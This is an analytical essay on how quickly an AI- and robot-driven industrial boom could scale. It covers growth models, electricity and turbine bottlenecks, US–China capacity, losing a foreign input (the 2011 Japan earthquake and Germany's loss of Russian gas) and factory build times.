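Binder summarizes the first doubling as taking roughly four to five years. This fairly represents the middle of his range, but it assumes that a country reinvests about half its output, far more than Americans do now. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent doesn't shorten this time further, because the industries that make equipment can't physically expand any faster.

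His model also simplifies by starting with a mature robot economy. This makes the change-over look too fast, because it leaves out the time investors would take to react and builders would take to learn. The model also starts from today's mix of industries, which could make the change-over look too slow, because companies may have built many more chip plants, power stations and automated factories by the time AGI arrives.

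The treatment of trade matters more for the politics. Binder holds net exports at their present level and has the country build all its additional capacity at home. This is pessimistic because a country in a boom would want to buy more equipment abroad, but optimistic because it assumes that existing imports keep arriving and that American factories can make more of anything the country needs. The 71 sectors are too broad to test whether the factories could do this, since they group gas turbines with tractors and large transformers with washing machines.

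### People who follow AI instructions

The change-over could begin before robots can do every job. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would push up the prices of physical goods and bring idle factories back into use. He thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect the tenfold gain from this stage to take a few years. Some of the three factors behind that gain are better supported than others.

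| Source of the gain | Assumed increase | Support |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | Two studies, which imply 1.6 and 1.9 times |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Three papers, which imply 1.7 to 3.7 times |
| Office staff who move to manual work | 2 times | None given |

Multiplying the three factors gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to about ten. Counting only the factors backed by studies would give an increase of between 2.7 and 7 times.

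The estimate for workers starts from how much output varies among people in the same, mostly manual, job. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would happen if AI raised the average worker to three standard deviations above the mean, which only about one worker in 700 now reaches. They assume performance follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. David Manheim, a researcher who commented on the note, objected that real performance may have a much longer upper tail. If a few workers are many times better than the average, AI could have more to teach everyone else. But some of the best workers' advantage may come from strength or practised manual skill, which advice through an earpiece can't supply.

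Evidence from office software and similar tools is mixed on whether AI narrows the gap between workers. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, an online review of this research, reports that small-scale studies mostly find the largest gains among less-skilled workers, while economy-wide data show more benefit to skilled and better-paid ones. One explanation it offers is that skilled workers are more likely to adopt AI. AI could then help less-skilled workers a great deal when they use it, but raise their overall output only a little because fewer of them do.

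The threefold gain from better management looks high. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI could lift the average firm two standard deviations above the mean. They chose two rather than three because, without advanced robots, AI can't quickly improve a firm's physical equipment. If AI closed only a third of the gap between average and 90th-percentile factories, as Binder expects, output would rise by about 17 percent rather than 200 percent. Multiplying the gains for workers and firms may also count some improvements twice, since good firms are productive partly because they hire and train good workers.

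More manual workers would help only where there is equipment for them to use. A workshop that closes at five could add a night shift, but steelworks and chemical plants typically run around the clock already. The gains might be larger in poorer countries, where a company could hire many low-paid workers and use AI to train and direct them. Even there, output might depend more on reliable power and good roads than on the workers' skills.

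Electricity is another reason to doubt the tenfold figure. If physical output rose tenfold while power generation doubled, each unit of output would need a fifth as much electricity. Some factories waste so much that they could make large savings, but the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows. A twofold or threefold gain seems more plausible for the economy as a whole, with larger gains in workshops and on building sites.

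### How quickly factories take up new methods

Firms would also have to adopt the new methods, and they have often been slow to adopt technology that was clearly profitable. American farmers were slow to plant hybrid corn, as steel firms were to install ovens that captured the useful by-products of making coke. For years after firms began using electricity and computers, economists struggled to find the benefits in national productivity figures.

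*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) examines a good historical case, the mechanization of cotton spinning in France. Households spun cotton until about 1800, when firms appeared with the new spinning machines. Every firm had therefore adopted the technology, so the delay in learning to use the machines can be separated from the delay in buying them. The early mills differed widely in productivity, and much of the industry's later growth came as the least productive ones disappeared. Mill owners had to work out how to run a factory as well as buy the machines.

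AI could shorten this learning, since one system could advise every factory and pass on what worked in the others. The French case also shows that an industry can change even if its existing producers don't change their methods. New mills replaced household spinning, and new robot factories could similarly open alongside older firms. Still, the people who built the first robot factories would have no experienced competitors to copy.

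Binder replies that slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference to when the explosion happens. He also argues that hiring an AI worker is more like hiring a skilled person than like learning to use a railway, and notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

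He is right that a delay in adoption needn't lower the growth rate that follows it. But if two countries get AGI at about the same time, slower adoption in one would give the other the same kind of head start as a chokepoint would.

### The energy that power plants need

The first doubling of electricity in Binder's model uses power plants like those the United States had in 2017, which ran mostly on fossil fuels. An economy that ran on today's solar farms instead would need at least eight months to double, because these farms take about a year to produce as much energy as it took to build them (their energy payback time).

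Binder also calculates a broader payback time for each industry, which counts the industry's own product wherever its supply chain uses it. For electricity from existing types of plant, payback takes about a month. In an economy that had replaced fossil fuels with electricity from solar panels, it would take nearly 19 months, because the panels need a lot of equipment and the factories that make them would use electricity where they now burn fuel.

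This explains why switching to solar power slows the whole economy so much. With emergency running and no equipment for human workers, the switch cuts the maximum growth rate from 1.15 a year to 0.48, ignoring construction lags. No other industry limits growth nearly as much. Starting from today's energy sources, making energy free would raise the maximum rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

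On these figures, a country in a hurry would burn gas if it could get the turbines. But the turbines have a long waiting list, while the world has more solar factories than it uses.

### The wait for turbines and transformers

GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 gigawatts of turbine orders and reservations in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 gigawatts and expected at least 130 by the end of 2026. Some are reservations for a place in the queue rather than firm orders, so a few customers may drop out.

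*GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Its customers increasingly include data centres. A buyer ordering then could wait longer for a turbine than the whole power supply takes to double in Binder's model.

The queue is also too small to double American electricity generation. If all 122 gigawatts ran without stopping, they would produce about 1,070 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of what the United States now generates. GE Vernova also has customers in many other countries.

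Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage between power plants and users, are another common source of delay. Buyers often wait two to four years for one, and the United States imports most of those it installs. GE Vernova's electrification business makes large transformers and switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits. In December 2025 the company expected that business's backlog to double from $30 billion to $60 billion by the end of 2028.

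Demand has since grown faster than GE Vernova planned for. In the same forecast, the company expected its total backlog to reach about $200 billion by the end of 2028. By October 2026, it expected to pass that figure before the end of the year, about two years early. That month it also agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current into a transformer. Even a transformer maker may have to secure its supply of parts.

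These queues show how long buyers wait when manufacturers expand cautiously. Binder's planner puts every available resource into expansion, so the queues don't refute his result. A turbine maker that adds factories for a boom can be left with idle plants when the boom ends. GE Vernova planned about $10 billion of capital spending from 2025 to 2028, and in October 2026 its board authorized it to buy back up to $20 billion of its shares. It may not use all of that, and it has probably raised its investment plans since 2025, but it is not reinvesting everything it can. A government could change the incentives by guaranteeing orders or paying for new factories, although those factories would also take time to build.

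Other types of power plant are easier to get. In November 2026 GE Vernova announced orders for seven wind turbines in Germany, with deliveries starting nine to twelve months later. Martucci reports that weak US demand for onshore wind was reducing the company's wind orders at the time. A country that insisted on gas could therefore face a bottleneck that another country avoided by building wind farms. But wind and solar output varies, so the second country would need more batteries, power lines or backup plants.

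### Which country could double first

By official figures, China added about 430 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 in the United States. Both countries added somewhat more in 2025, and China still added roughly ten times as much as the United States.

Comparing new capacity overstates the difference between China and America in electricity growth. More than four-fifths of China's new capacity in 2024 was solar and wind, which produce less over a year than the same capacity of gas or nuclear plants. China's electricity output has recently grown by 5 to 7 percent a year, and America's by 2 or 3 percent. Either country's output would have to grow by 19 percent a year to double in four years.

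China's electricity output last doubled over the 12 years to 2024, from about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year to 10,000. American output rose only slightly in that time. This record probably understates what both countries could do in a takeoff, because power companies don't build plants without customers, and American demand was flat for most of the period. But China has kept its builders and equipment makers busy, while the United States would have to expand its own from a much smaller base.

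China also has more than 80 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity at every main stage of solar panel production, from purified silicon to finished panels. It makes over three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and nearly all of the lithium iron phosphate cells that most new grid batteries use. It also has a large transformer industry.

The world's solar factories can make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, well above what customers buy. Each gigawatt produces around 1.5 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so a full year's production would add roughly 1,500 terawatt-hours to annual output. That is about a third of the electricity America generates in a year and 15 percent of what China does. If either country got every panel and the factories never expanded, the United States could double its output in about three years and China in about seven.

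The calculation leaves out the land, the labour to install the panels, and the batteries and power lines needed to use the electricity at night. It also assumes the United States gets the entire output of an industry that is mostly in China. Still, the United States has less electricity to double, so it could do so sooner if it could buy enough Chinese equipment. Without that equipment, it would depend on its place in the queue for gas turbines, on much smaller solar and battery factories, and on whatever it could build from scratch.

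China therefore looks likely to double its electricity supply first if each country has to rely mainly on its own factories. China's supply is already more than twice as large, so the United States could double its own and still have less than China has today. With free trade, the United States could double first, but its growth would then depend on whether China kept selling to it.

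## What happens when an essential input comes from another country

If China stopped selling batteries and solar panels, a country that relied on them would have to find another seller, make its own or do without. The damage to its growth would depend on how long it took to replace them and whether its factories could use something else in the meantime.

### One scarce input

The simplest case is a fixed recipe. Suppose a robot needs 30 motors and one battery. A factory with 3,000 motors and 40 batteries can build only 40 robots, and buying more motors won't help. If each unit of output Y takes an amount a₁ of the first input, a₂ of the second and so on, and the factory has X₁, X₂ and so on in supply, then

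Y = min(X₁/a₁, X₂/a₂, …)

Economists use a Leontief production function to describe production that needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Prices don't appear in the function, so a shortage of a part that costs a few cents can limit production as much as a shortage of one that costs thousands of dollars.

Most producers have some flexibility. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which they change the ratio between two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is 0.05 and gas becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to everything else, firms cut their use of gas relative to other inputs by about half a percent. The constant-elasticity production function turns this into a formula for output:

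Y = (sXʳ + (1 − s)Zʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

X is the supply of one input and Z is the supply of everything else, both relative to their normal levels, and s is the input's normal share of total cost. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes the fixed recipe. The input is essential if σ is one or less, because output then falls to zero without it, but producers can still make some output without it if σ is higher.

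The table shows the percentage of output lost when an input that normally makes up 1 percent of costs becomes scarce and the supply of everything else stays the same.

| Elasticity (σ) | Lose 20% of the input | Lose 50% | Lose 90% | Lose all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 36 | 87 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 39 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 |

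Even a tiny elasticity of substitution gives good protection against a small shortage, because producers need to replace only a little of the input, but it gives almost no protection against a nearly complete cut-off.

The formula also shows how much harm a foreign supplier could do just by not expanding. If σ is below one and everything else grows without limit while the input stays fixed, output cannot exceed (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. For an input that starts at 1 percent of costs, this limit is about seven times the starting level if σ is 0.3, but only 1.27 times if σ is 0.05.

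### Tasks that only people can do

Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to tasks instead of materials. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. They calculate that if AI made that work infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by only 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less with their preferred value of 0.3. They also calculate that infinite productivity in half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18 percent if σ were 0.3, by 50 percent if it were 0.5, and infinitely if it were one.

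*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines work as a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, and can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy expands.

Bottlenecks don't stop growth in Restrepo's model, however. It assumes that computers could do any job given enough computing power, including physical jobs if they control machines, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. If a bottleneck task were left to people alone, the amount of it done would stay fixed while everything else grew, so using computers for the task would eventually be worthwhile. Once computers do all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power.

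No amount of work can produce some inputs. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give rare earths as an example in *Discussion*, their comment on the model, and note that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers. They also question whether computing power will keep growing so easily. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, though the kind of chips used for AI kept improving quickly for longer.

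Another objection is that physical work may be much harder to automate than office work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking things up, often take far more computing power than tasks people find difficult, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) therefore assumes that physical tasks need much more computing power and that some can't be automated at all. People keep doing those tasks and continue to earn a share of national income. In the paper's numerical example, computers take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

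These dates deserve no weight. The example starts with computing power of 10²² operations a year, but Bara's introduction gives that figure as the world's capacity per second. A year has about 30 million seconds, so correcting this would move the date for physical work from 92 years away to about six. The example also covers only about 500,000 workers, and a realistic workforce would delay the date again by decades. The general argument is more useful, but it is mainly about wages. Bara sets σ between cognitive and physical work to one, so output keeps growing even if the amount of physical work is fixed, though only half as fast as computing power. Growth would eventually stall only if σ were below one.

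The think tank Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) raises the problem of finding buyers. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. People would also spend more of their income on services that still need human workers, as those became expensive relative to manufactured goods. The essay therefore doubts that GDP could grow by 30 percent a year for long. This objection is stronger against forecasts of GDP than against forecasts of physical output, because a government that wants weapons or an industrial lead over a rival doesn't need consumers to buy what its factories make.

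### Moving workers and leaving sectors behind

Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can do the remaining ones, which makes the calculated gain in output much larger. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in 95 percent of tasks would multiply output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 with σ at 0.3, if the amount of work on the remaining tasks stayed the same. If the freed workers all moved to those tasks, the work done on them would increase 20-fold, and output would rise by a further factor of 20, to about 72 times its starting level. With fixed recipes, the first factor would be one and the second would still be 20, so output would rise 20-fold, which is the figure Binder uses.

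Workers can't always move easily to other tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of how AI could affect the economy, lets users assume either that all displaced workers move to other tasks or that they all stop working. The truth is probably in between, since an office worker could learn to pack boxes fairly quickly, but not to rewire a building.

Jones and Tonetti already let workers move between tasks in their growth simulations, so this reply doesn't explain why their forecasts are so much slower than Binder's. The speed of automation matters more. When they assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian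 Investor says growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in their fastest scenario, perhaps citing a later version, but predicts at least 30 percent, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

A second reply is that some sectors don't need to grow at all. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a LessWrong post from January 2026 by a manufacturing engineer, criticizes the common claim that automating a share x of the economy can raise output by at most a factor of 1/(1 − x). The claim assumes that every sector has to grow in step, but a country with ten times as many factories doesn't need ten times as many lawyers or doctors. In the engineer's example, a group of automated mines and factories that make their own equipment could keep growing even if nobody ever automated hospitals.

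One commenter objected that a self-contained group of industries would have to be about as large as a big country's economy, because almost every industry is within a few steps of steel, concrete, copper wire and many other basic goods, and the group would need all of them. The engineer agreed that it would be very large, but expected it to be much smaller than today's manufacturing sector, which mostly makes consumer goods. The two positions are compatible, and Binder's model supports the idea that services can lag behind. But if the smallest self-contained group is as large as a big country's economy, most countries will need to trade to be part of one.

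The engineer also lists things the group might have to buy from outside, such as semiconductors and rare earths. An automated economy could grow without lawyers but would still depend on whoever sold it chips and magnets. Economic models of AI rarely cover this dependence. GATE includes complementary tasks, extra costs for investing quickly and an optional fixed input such as land or natural resources. But it has a single planner for the whole economy, so no country can withhold anything from another.

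### Losing a foreign input

The numbers in this example are made up, except for the growth rate. Two countries have automated industries of equal size that grow at 0.59 a year, which is Binder's rate for emergency running with construction lags. One country loses an imported input that it needs for all new equipment. It has enough in stock to keep growing for six months, but needs three years to develop its own supply. Its industry stops growing for two and a half years while its rival's continues, leaving the rival's exp(0.59 × 2.5), or about 4.4, times as large. If both countries were growing at 2 percent a year, the same interruption would leave the first country only about 5 percent behind.

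Now suppose the country can immediately make a substitute at ten times the cost. If the input normally makes up 0.5 percent of total costs, total costs rise by 4.5 percent. That lowers the growth rate from 0.59 to roughly 0.56, and after three years the rival's industry is only about 8 percent larger. A country preparing for an embargo should worry much less about the price of a substitute than about how long it would take to get one and how long its stocks would last.

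The next table shows how many times larger the rival's industry would be by the time the first country replaced the input, if no substitute were available in the meantime.

| Time to replace the input | Stock lasts 6 months | Stock lasts 1 year | Stock lasts 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 years | 14 | 11 | 5.9 |

Stockpiling enough of the input would be difficult because a growing industry uses more of it every month. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a stock equal to three years of today's use would last only about 21 months. To keep growing for the full three years, the country would need more than eight years of today's use. That might be possible for a metal that companies buy by the ton, but it would be much harder for advanced chips, which become outdated in storage.

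A complete standstill is an extreme assumption, since industries that don't need the input could keep expanding for a while. The country might also get some of the input through smugglers or third countries. On the other hand, the example assumes that existing factories keep running without new supplies. If they used up the input every day, as a chemical plant uses gas, output would fall.

### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

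Past supply cut-offs give some idea of how quickly producers can substitute for a missing input. An earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points that month and did not return to its trend until July. *Bottleneck model for estimation of economic damage of earthquakes* (Shimoda, Fujikawa and Watanabe) describes how damage to car-parts plants in one region halted assembly lines across the country, and concludes that car makers could not substitute for the missing parts at all in the short run.

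Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used the disaster to measure how easily American factories could replace missing inputs. They combined US customs records with ownership data to compare the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies with other multinationals. The subsidiaries bought about 22 percent of their inputs from Japan, compared with 1 percent for other firms. Monthly output figures weren't available, so they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy.

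Output at the Japanese-owned firms fell almost one-for-one with their imported inputs, and with no delay, as would happen if inputs had to be used in fixed proportions. The study also directly estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ). For the Japanese-owned firms, σ was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and only 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's own workers and equipment. For other firms that used Japanese inputs, σ between materials was higher, at 0.42 to 0.62.

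These results are good evidence about the first few months of a cut-off, but Boehm and colleagues warn that an elasticity depends on the length and type of the disruption. Japan's largest ports reopened within days, and its factories were recovering by the summer. A car maker that expected its old supplier back soon had little reason to redesign a part or train a new supplier. It would have a much stronger reason to do so under an embargo that might last for years.

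### Germany without Russian gas

Germany had longer to adapt to a cut-off in 2022. It was importing about 55 percent of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine that February, and politicians and economists argued about what would happen if the gas stopped. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published on 7 March, forecast a loss of between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP. Its pessimistic case used a 30 percent fall in gas supplies and a σ of 0.1. Other studies, including some funded by trade unions and business associations, predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that don't work.

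Russia began reducing deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, report that German gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 was about 20 percent lower than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26 percent and households cut theirs by 17 percent. GDP still grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

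Moll and Schularick helped write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. Nobody can observe what German GDP would have been if the gas had kept flowing, but the most pessimistic forecasts were clearly wrong. A forecast of a 12 percent loss could be right only if the economy would have grown by around 12 percent with Russian gas.

Output of chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive goods fell by up to 20 percent during the gas shortage, but industrial production as a whole hardly changed. Many people had expected the shortage to shut down chemical plants, then the factories that bought their products, and so on through the rest of industry. Manufacturers could buy many of the missing products abroad. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that the forecast depended on governments keeping the incentive to save gas, and credits good policy with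 much of the outcome.

Moll and colleagues calculate that if Russian gas had stopped at the end of March 2022, and Germans had used the same amount of gas as they did, Germany's gas stores would still have been about 25 percent full at the end of the following winter. The actual figure was about 65 percent. This contradicts some skeptics, who thought Germany had survived only because it spent the summer filling its stores. The extra months of Russian gas made the country safer, but they weren't essential.

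Moll and colleagues' lesson for a possible conflict over Taiwan is that people shouldn't underestimate how well market economies adapt. This is reasonable for goods that many countries sell. Germany replaced much of its Russian gas with gas from elsewhere, including American gas shipped to Dutch ports, so it had to use only 20 percent less. In the first table above, with σ at 0.05, a shortage of this size reduces output by 2.7 percent, while losing half of the input reduces it by 36 percent. A country that lost its only source of a specialized machine or refined metal would face a much larger shortage than Germany did.

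Losing an essential input could stall a country's industrial explosion while doing little damage to its wider economy. US manufacturing output fell by only about one percentage point after the Japanese earthquake, even though some firms suffered badly. Robots and machine tools are a very small part of today's economy, so a country could lose the ability to make more of them with hardly any effect on GDP.

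AI might shorten the time it takes to replace a foreign input, although a new supplier would still have to build a factory. Millions of AI engineers could search for substitutes, redesign products to avoid the missing part and help new suppliers fix production problems. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* argues that many manufacturing failures come from poor engineering and lost knowledge, which AI could help with.

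## How long factories take to build in different countries

A new supplier can't sell anything until it has a working factory. Tesla built one in Shanghai in about eight months. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, will have taken nearly five years to get its second Arizona plant working.

Most projects go through the stages below, although a company can overlap some of them, for example by ordering machines before the building has a roof.

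| Stage | What mainly sets its length |
|---|---|
| Design and permits | How many agencies must approve the plans, and whether work may start before the last approval |
| Construction | The size of the building and the supply of experienced crews |
| Equipment delivery | The equipment makers' order queues |
| Installation | The number of machines, and the pipes and cables each one needs |
| Test running | How long one batch takes to make, and how many faults it reveals |
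| Reaching full yield | How many trial batches engineers need before nearly everything they make works |

The last two stages are fairly short in a plant that assembles familiar products, but they can take years in a chip plant, where installation is a much bigger job. Semiconductor Digest, reporting a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of the construction firm Exyte, gives the example of a plant with 2,000 machines and about 50 connections to each. Building a plant like this takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, equal to a year's work for 15,000 to 20,000 people.

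### Tesla in China, Texas and Germany

Tesla's Shanghai car plant is the usual example of a fast build. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*, Tesla went from permits to a finished plant in 168 working days. That is nearly eight months, though people often shorten it to 168 days, which would be under six. The Shanghai government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) puts the same project at 12 months because it counts until the plant went into operation in January 2020.

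Local officials helped a great deal. InsideEVs reports that Tesla received the plant's acceptance certificate three days after asking for it. Tesla later built a battery plant nearby, which took nine months from groundbreaking in May 2024 to the start of production. A simplified approval process for that project had been underway since December 2023, according to the Shanghai government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024), so the project took about 14 months including approvals.

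Tesla built car plants in Texas and Germany soon after the one in Shanghai, and Manufacturing Magazine (2021) listed both as still under construction in April 2021. From the start of site work to the first car deliveries, Tesla took about 12 months in Shanghai, 20 in Texas and 25 in Germany. Permits most clearly delayed the German plant. Tesla built most of it under provisional permits but couldn't sell cars made there until it got the final permit in March 2022. The pandemic disrupted work on the two later plants and the Texan one is much larger, so the comparison is imperfect.

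*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually 10 to 12. It estimates two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's plants fit these estimates reasonably well, though its Texas plant took less than two years.

In a takeoff, a country that takes two years to build each plant instead of one would grow more slowly and get its first wave of factories a year late. The average lag is about half the construction time, so its lag would be a year instead of six months. In the one-industry model, with equipment that produces 0.8 of its own value a year, the longer lag lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.49 a year. The late start would leave a faster-building rival 1.8 times as large, because the rival would have grown at 0.59 for a year. The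 slower growth would take about six years to widen the gap by that factor again.

### Converting existing plants

A country that builds slowly can save time by converting existing factories. The building, the power connection and most of the permits are already in place, so the company only has to clear out the old production lines, then install and test new ones. Denain and Rivière estimate that completely converting an American car assembly plant takes six to ten months, about as long as a fast new build in China. China would gain little from conversion because it already builds new factories quickly.

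Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, reportedly took eight to ten months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. But Ford stopped making the old model there in December 2025 and planned to launch its electric truck in 2027, so more than a year will have passed between the end of one model and the launch of the next. Switching from cars to robots would be a bigger change than switching between kinds of car.

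Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses weight to estimate how many robots converted car plants could make. The world makes about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, and if converted plants could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make over 800 million robots a year. Readers on LessWrong objected that a kilogram of robot contains far more motors and joints than a kilogram of car, and so needs more machine time. They are probably right, which makes weight a poor guide to a converted plant's output.

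### Chip plants

The best industry-wide data on how long factories take to build cover chip plants. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a report for the Georgetown think tank CSET, covers about 635 new chip plants from 1990 to 2020, which took an average of 682 days, or 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. Industry-wide data give a better idea of what is normal than the fast projects that attract the most attention, such as Tesla's Shanghai plant, which PMI included in its *Most Influential Projects 2020* because of its speed.

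| Region | Average days from construction to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

VerWey doesn't give medians, and a few stalled projects can raise an average, so a typical plant probably took somewhat less time to build. The figures also exclude extensions to existing plants, which leading chipmakers often use to add capacity.

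China looks much less exceptional here than it does in car plants. It built more slowly than Japan, South Korea and Taiwan over the full period, though its average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when it built 95 plants. For the very largest plants, China's average of 655 days was the lowest in the world, but only by nine days. Foreign companies owned most of its large advanced plants.

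In the United States, by contrast, average construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new plants fell from 55 to 22. VerWey partly blames environmental and other permits. These figures are weak evidence for that, because they count from the start of construction, when a company already has most of its permits. Lack of practice seems a better explanation. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that the United States had gone more than 20 years without large-scale chip plant construction, so few American builders have done it before.

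Blaschitz also emphasizes experience. He says that an American plant takes 38 months from the start of permits and design until it can make chips, and a European one 34, while a very large plant in Taiwan took about 20. Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half the detail in Western ones, he says, because the crews build chip plants all the time and don't need it. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives a Taiwanese average of 19 months, but only until the builder hands over the plant, which may be well before it makes chips. Exyte sells construction services and planning software to chipmakers, so it has a reason to stress how much time better planning could save. Still, its American figure of 38 months agrees well with VerWey's 918 days, or 30 months, which leaves about eight months for permits and design.

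TSMC's site in Arizona shows where the time goes after that.

| Arizona plant | Construction began | First machines moved in | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Second | By December 2022 | Planned for late 2026 | Planned for second half of 2027 |
| Third | April 2025 | Planned for September 2027 | Planned by 2030 |
| Fifth | December 2026 | No date announced | No date announced |

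TSMC took about three and a half years to bring its first Arizona plant to volume production, including about 20 months to get it ready for machines. Its first plant in Japan, which makes older and simpler chips, took 32 months. The Arizona plant eventually matched Taiwan's yields, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*.

The second Arizona plant has taken longer overall, partly because TSMC was in no hurry. In December 2022 TSMC (2022) expected it to open in 2026. The company later delayed this to 2028, then moved it up to 2027 because American customers wanted more chips (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). The structure was complete in 2025 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026), but the machines are due in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves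 past initial hurdles*, 2026). TSMC plans to reach volume production about a year after they arrive, half the time it needed at the first plant. If it succeeds, that will be good evidence that a country's second plant goes faster than its first.

Delays like these often have commercial causes. TrendForce found that TSMC, Intel and Samsung had all fallen behind schedule in the United States, and linked Samsung's delay in Texas to missing subsidies. Intel has since put off its Ohio plant until 2030 or 2031. In a takeoff, high demand for chips would give companies little reason to wait, so they could build American plants faster than these schedules suggest.

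SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new chip plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with no shortcuts. Wei was responding to a question about Elon Musk's plans for a rival plant, and TSMC would benefit if competitors gave up. But the company's own spending is consistent with that timeline. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Significantly Higher Capex Over Next 3 Years* (2026), TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and Wei expected this to add little output that year and only slightly more in 2027.

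### How fast production has grown in wartime

Build times show how long a country must wait for its first new factories. Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly output grew when governments suddenly wanted far more of a product. The table gives each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's. Acceleration is the multiple after this jump in demand divided by the multiple before it.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
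|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that, in the most comparable cases, a demand shock multiplies the ratio of one year's output to the previous year's by 1.4 to 2.2. Output that had been growing by 20 percent a year would then grow by 68 to 164 percent a year, and its doubling time would fall from almost four years to between 9 and 16 months.

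Their range leaves out the highest and lowest results. The lowest is for drones, the only robots in the table. Denain and Rivière say drone makers started in small workshops and reached more than two million drones a year, which is hard to reconcile with growth of only 32 percent a year. The figure may cover a much wider class of drones, most of which had nothing to do with the war. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the range is then based on four cases, all of them weapons.

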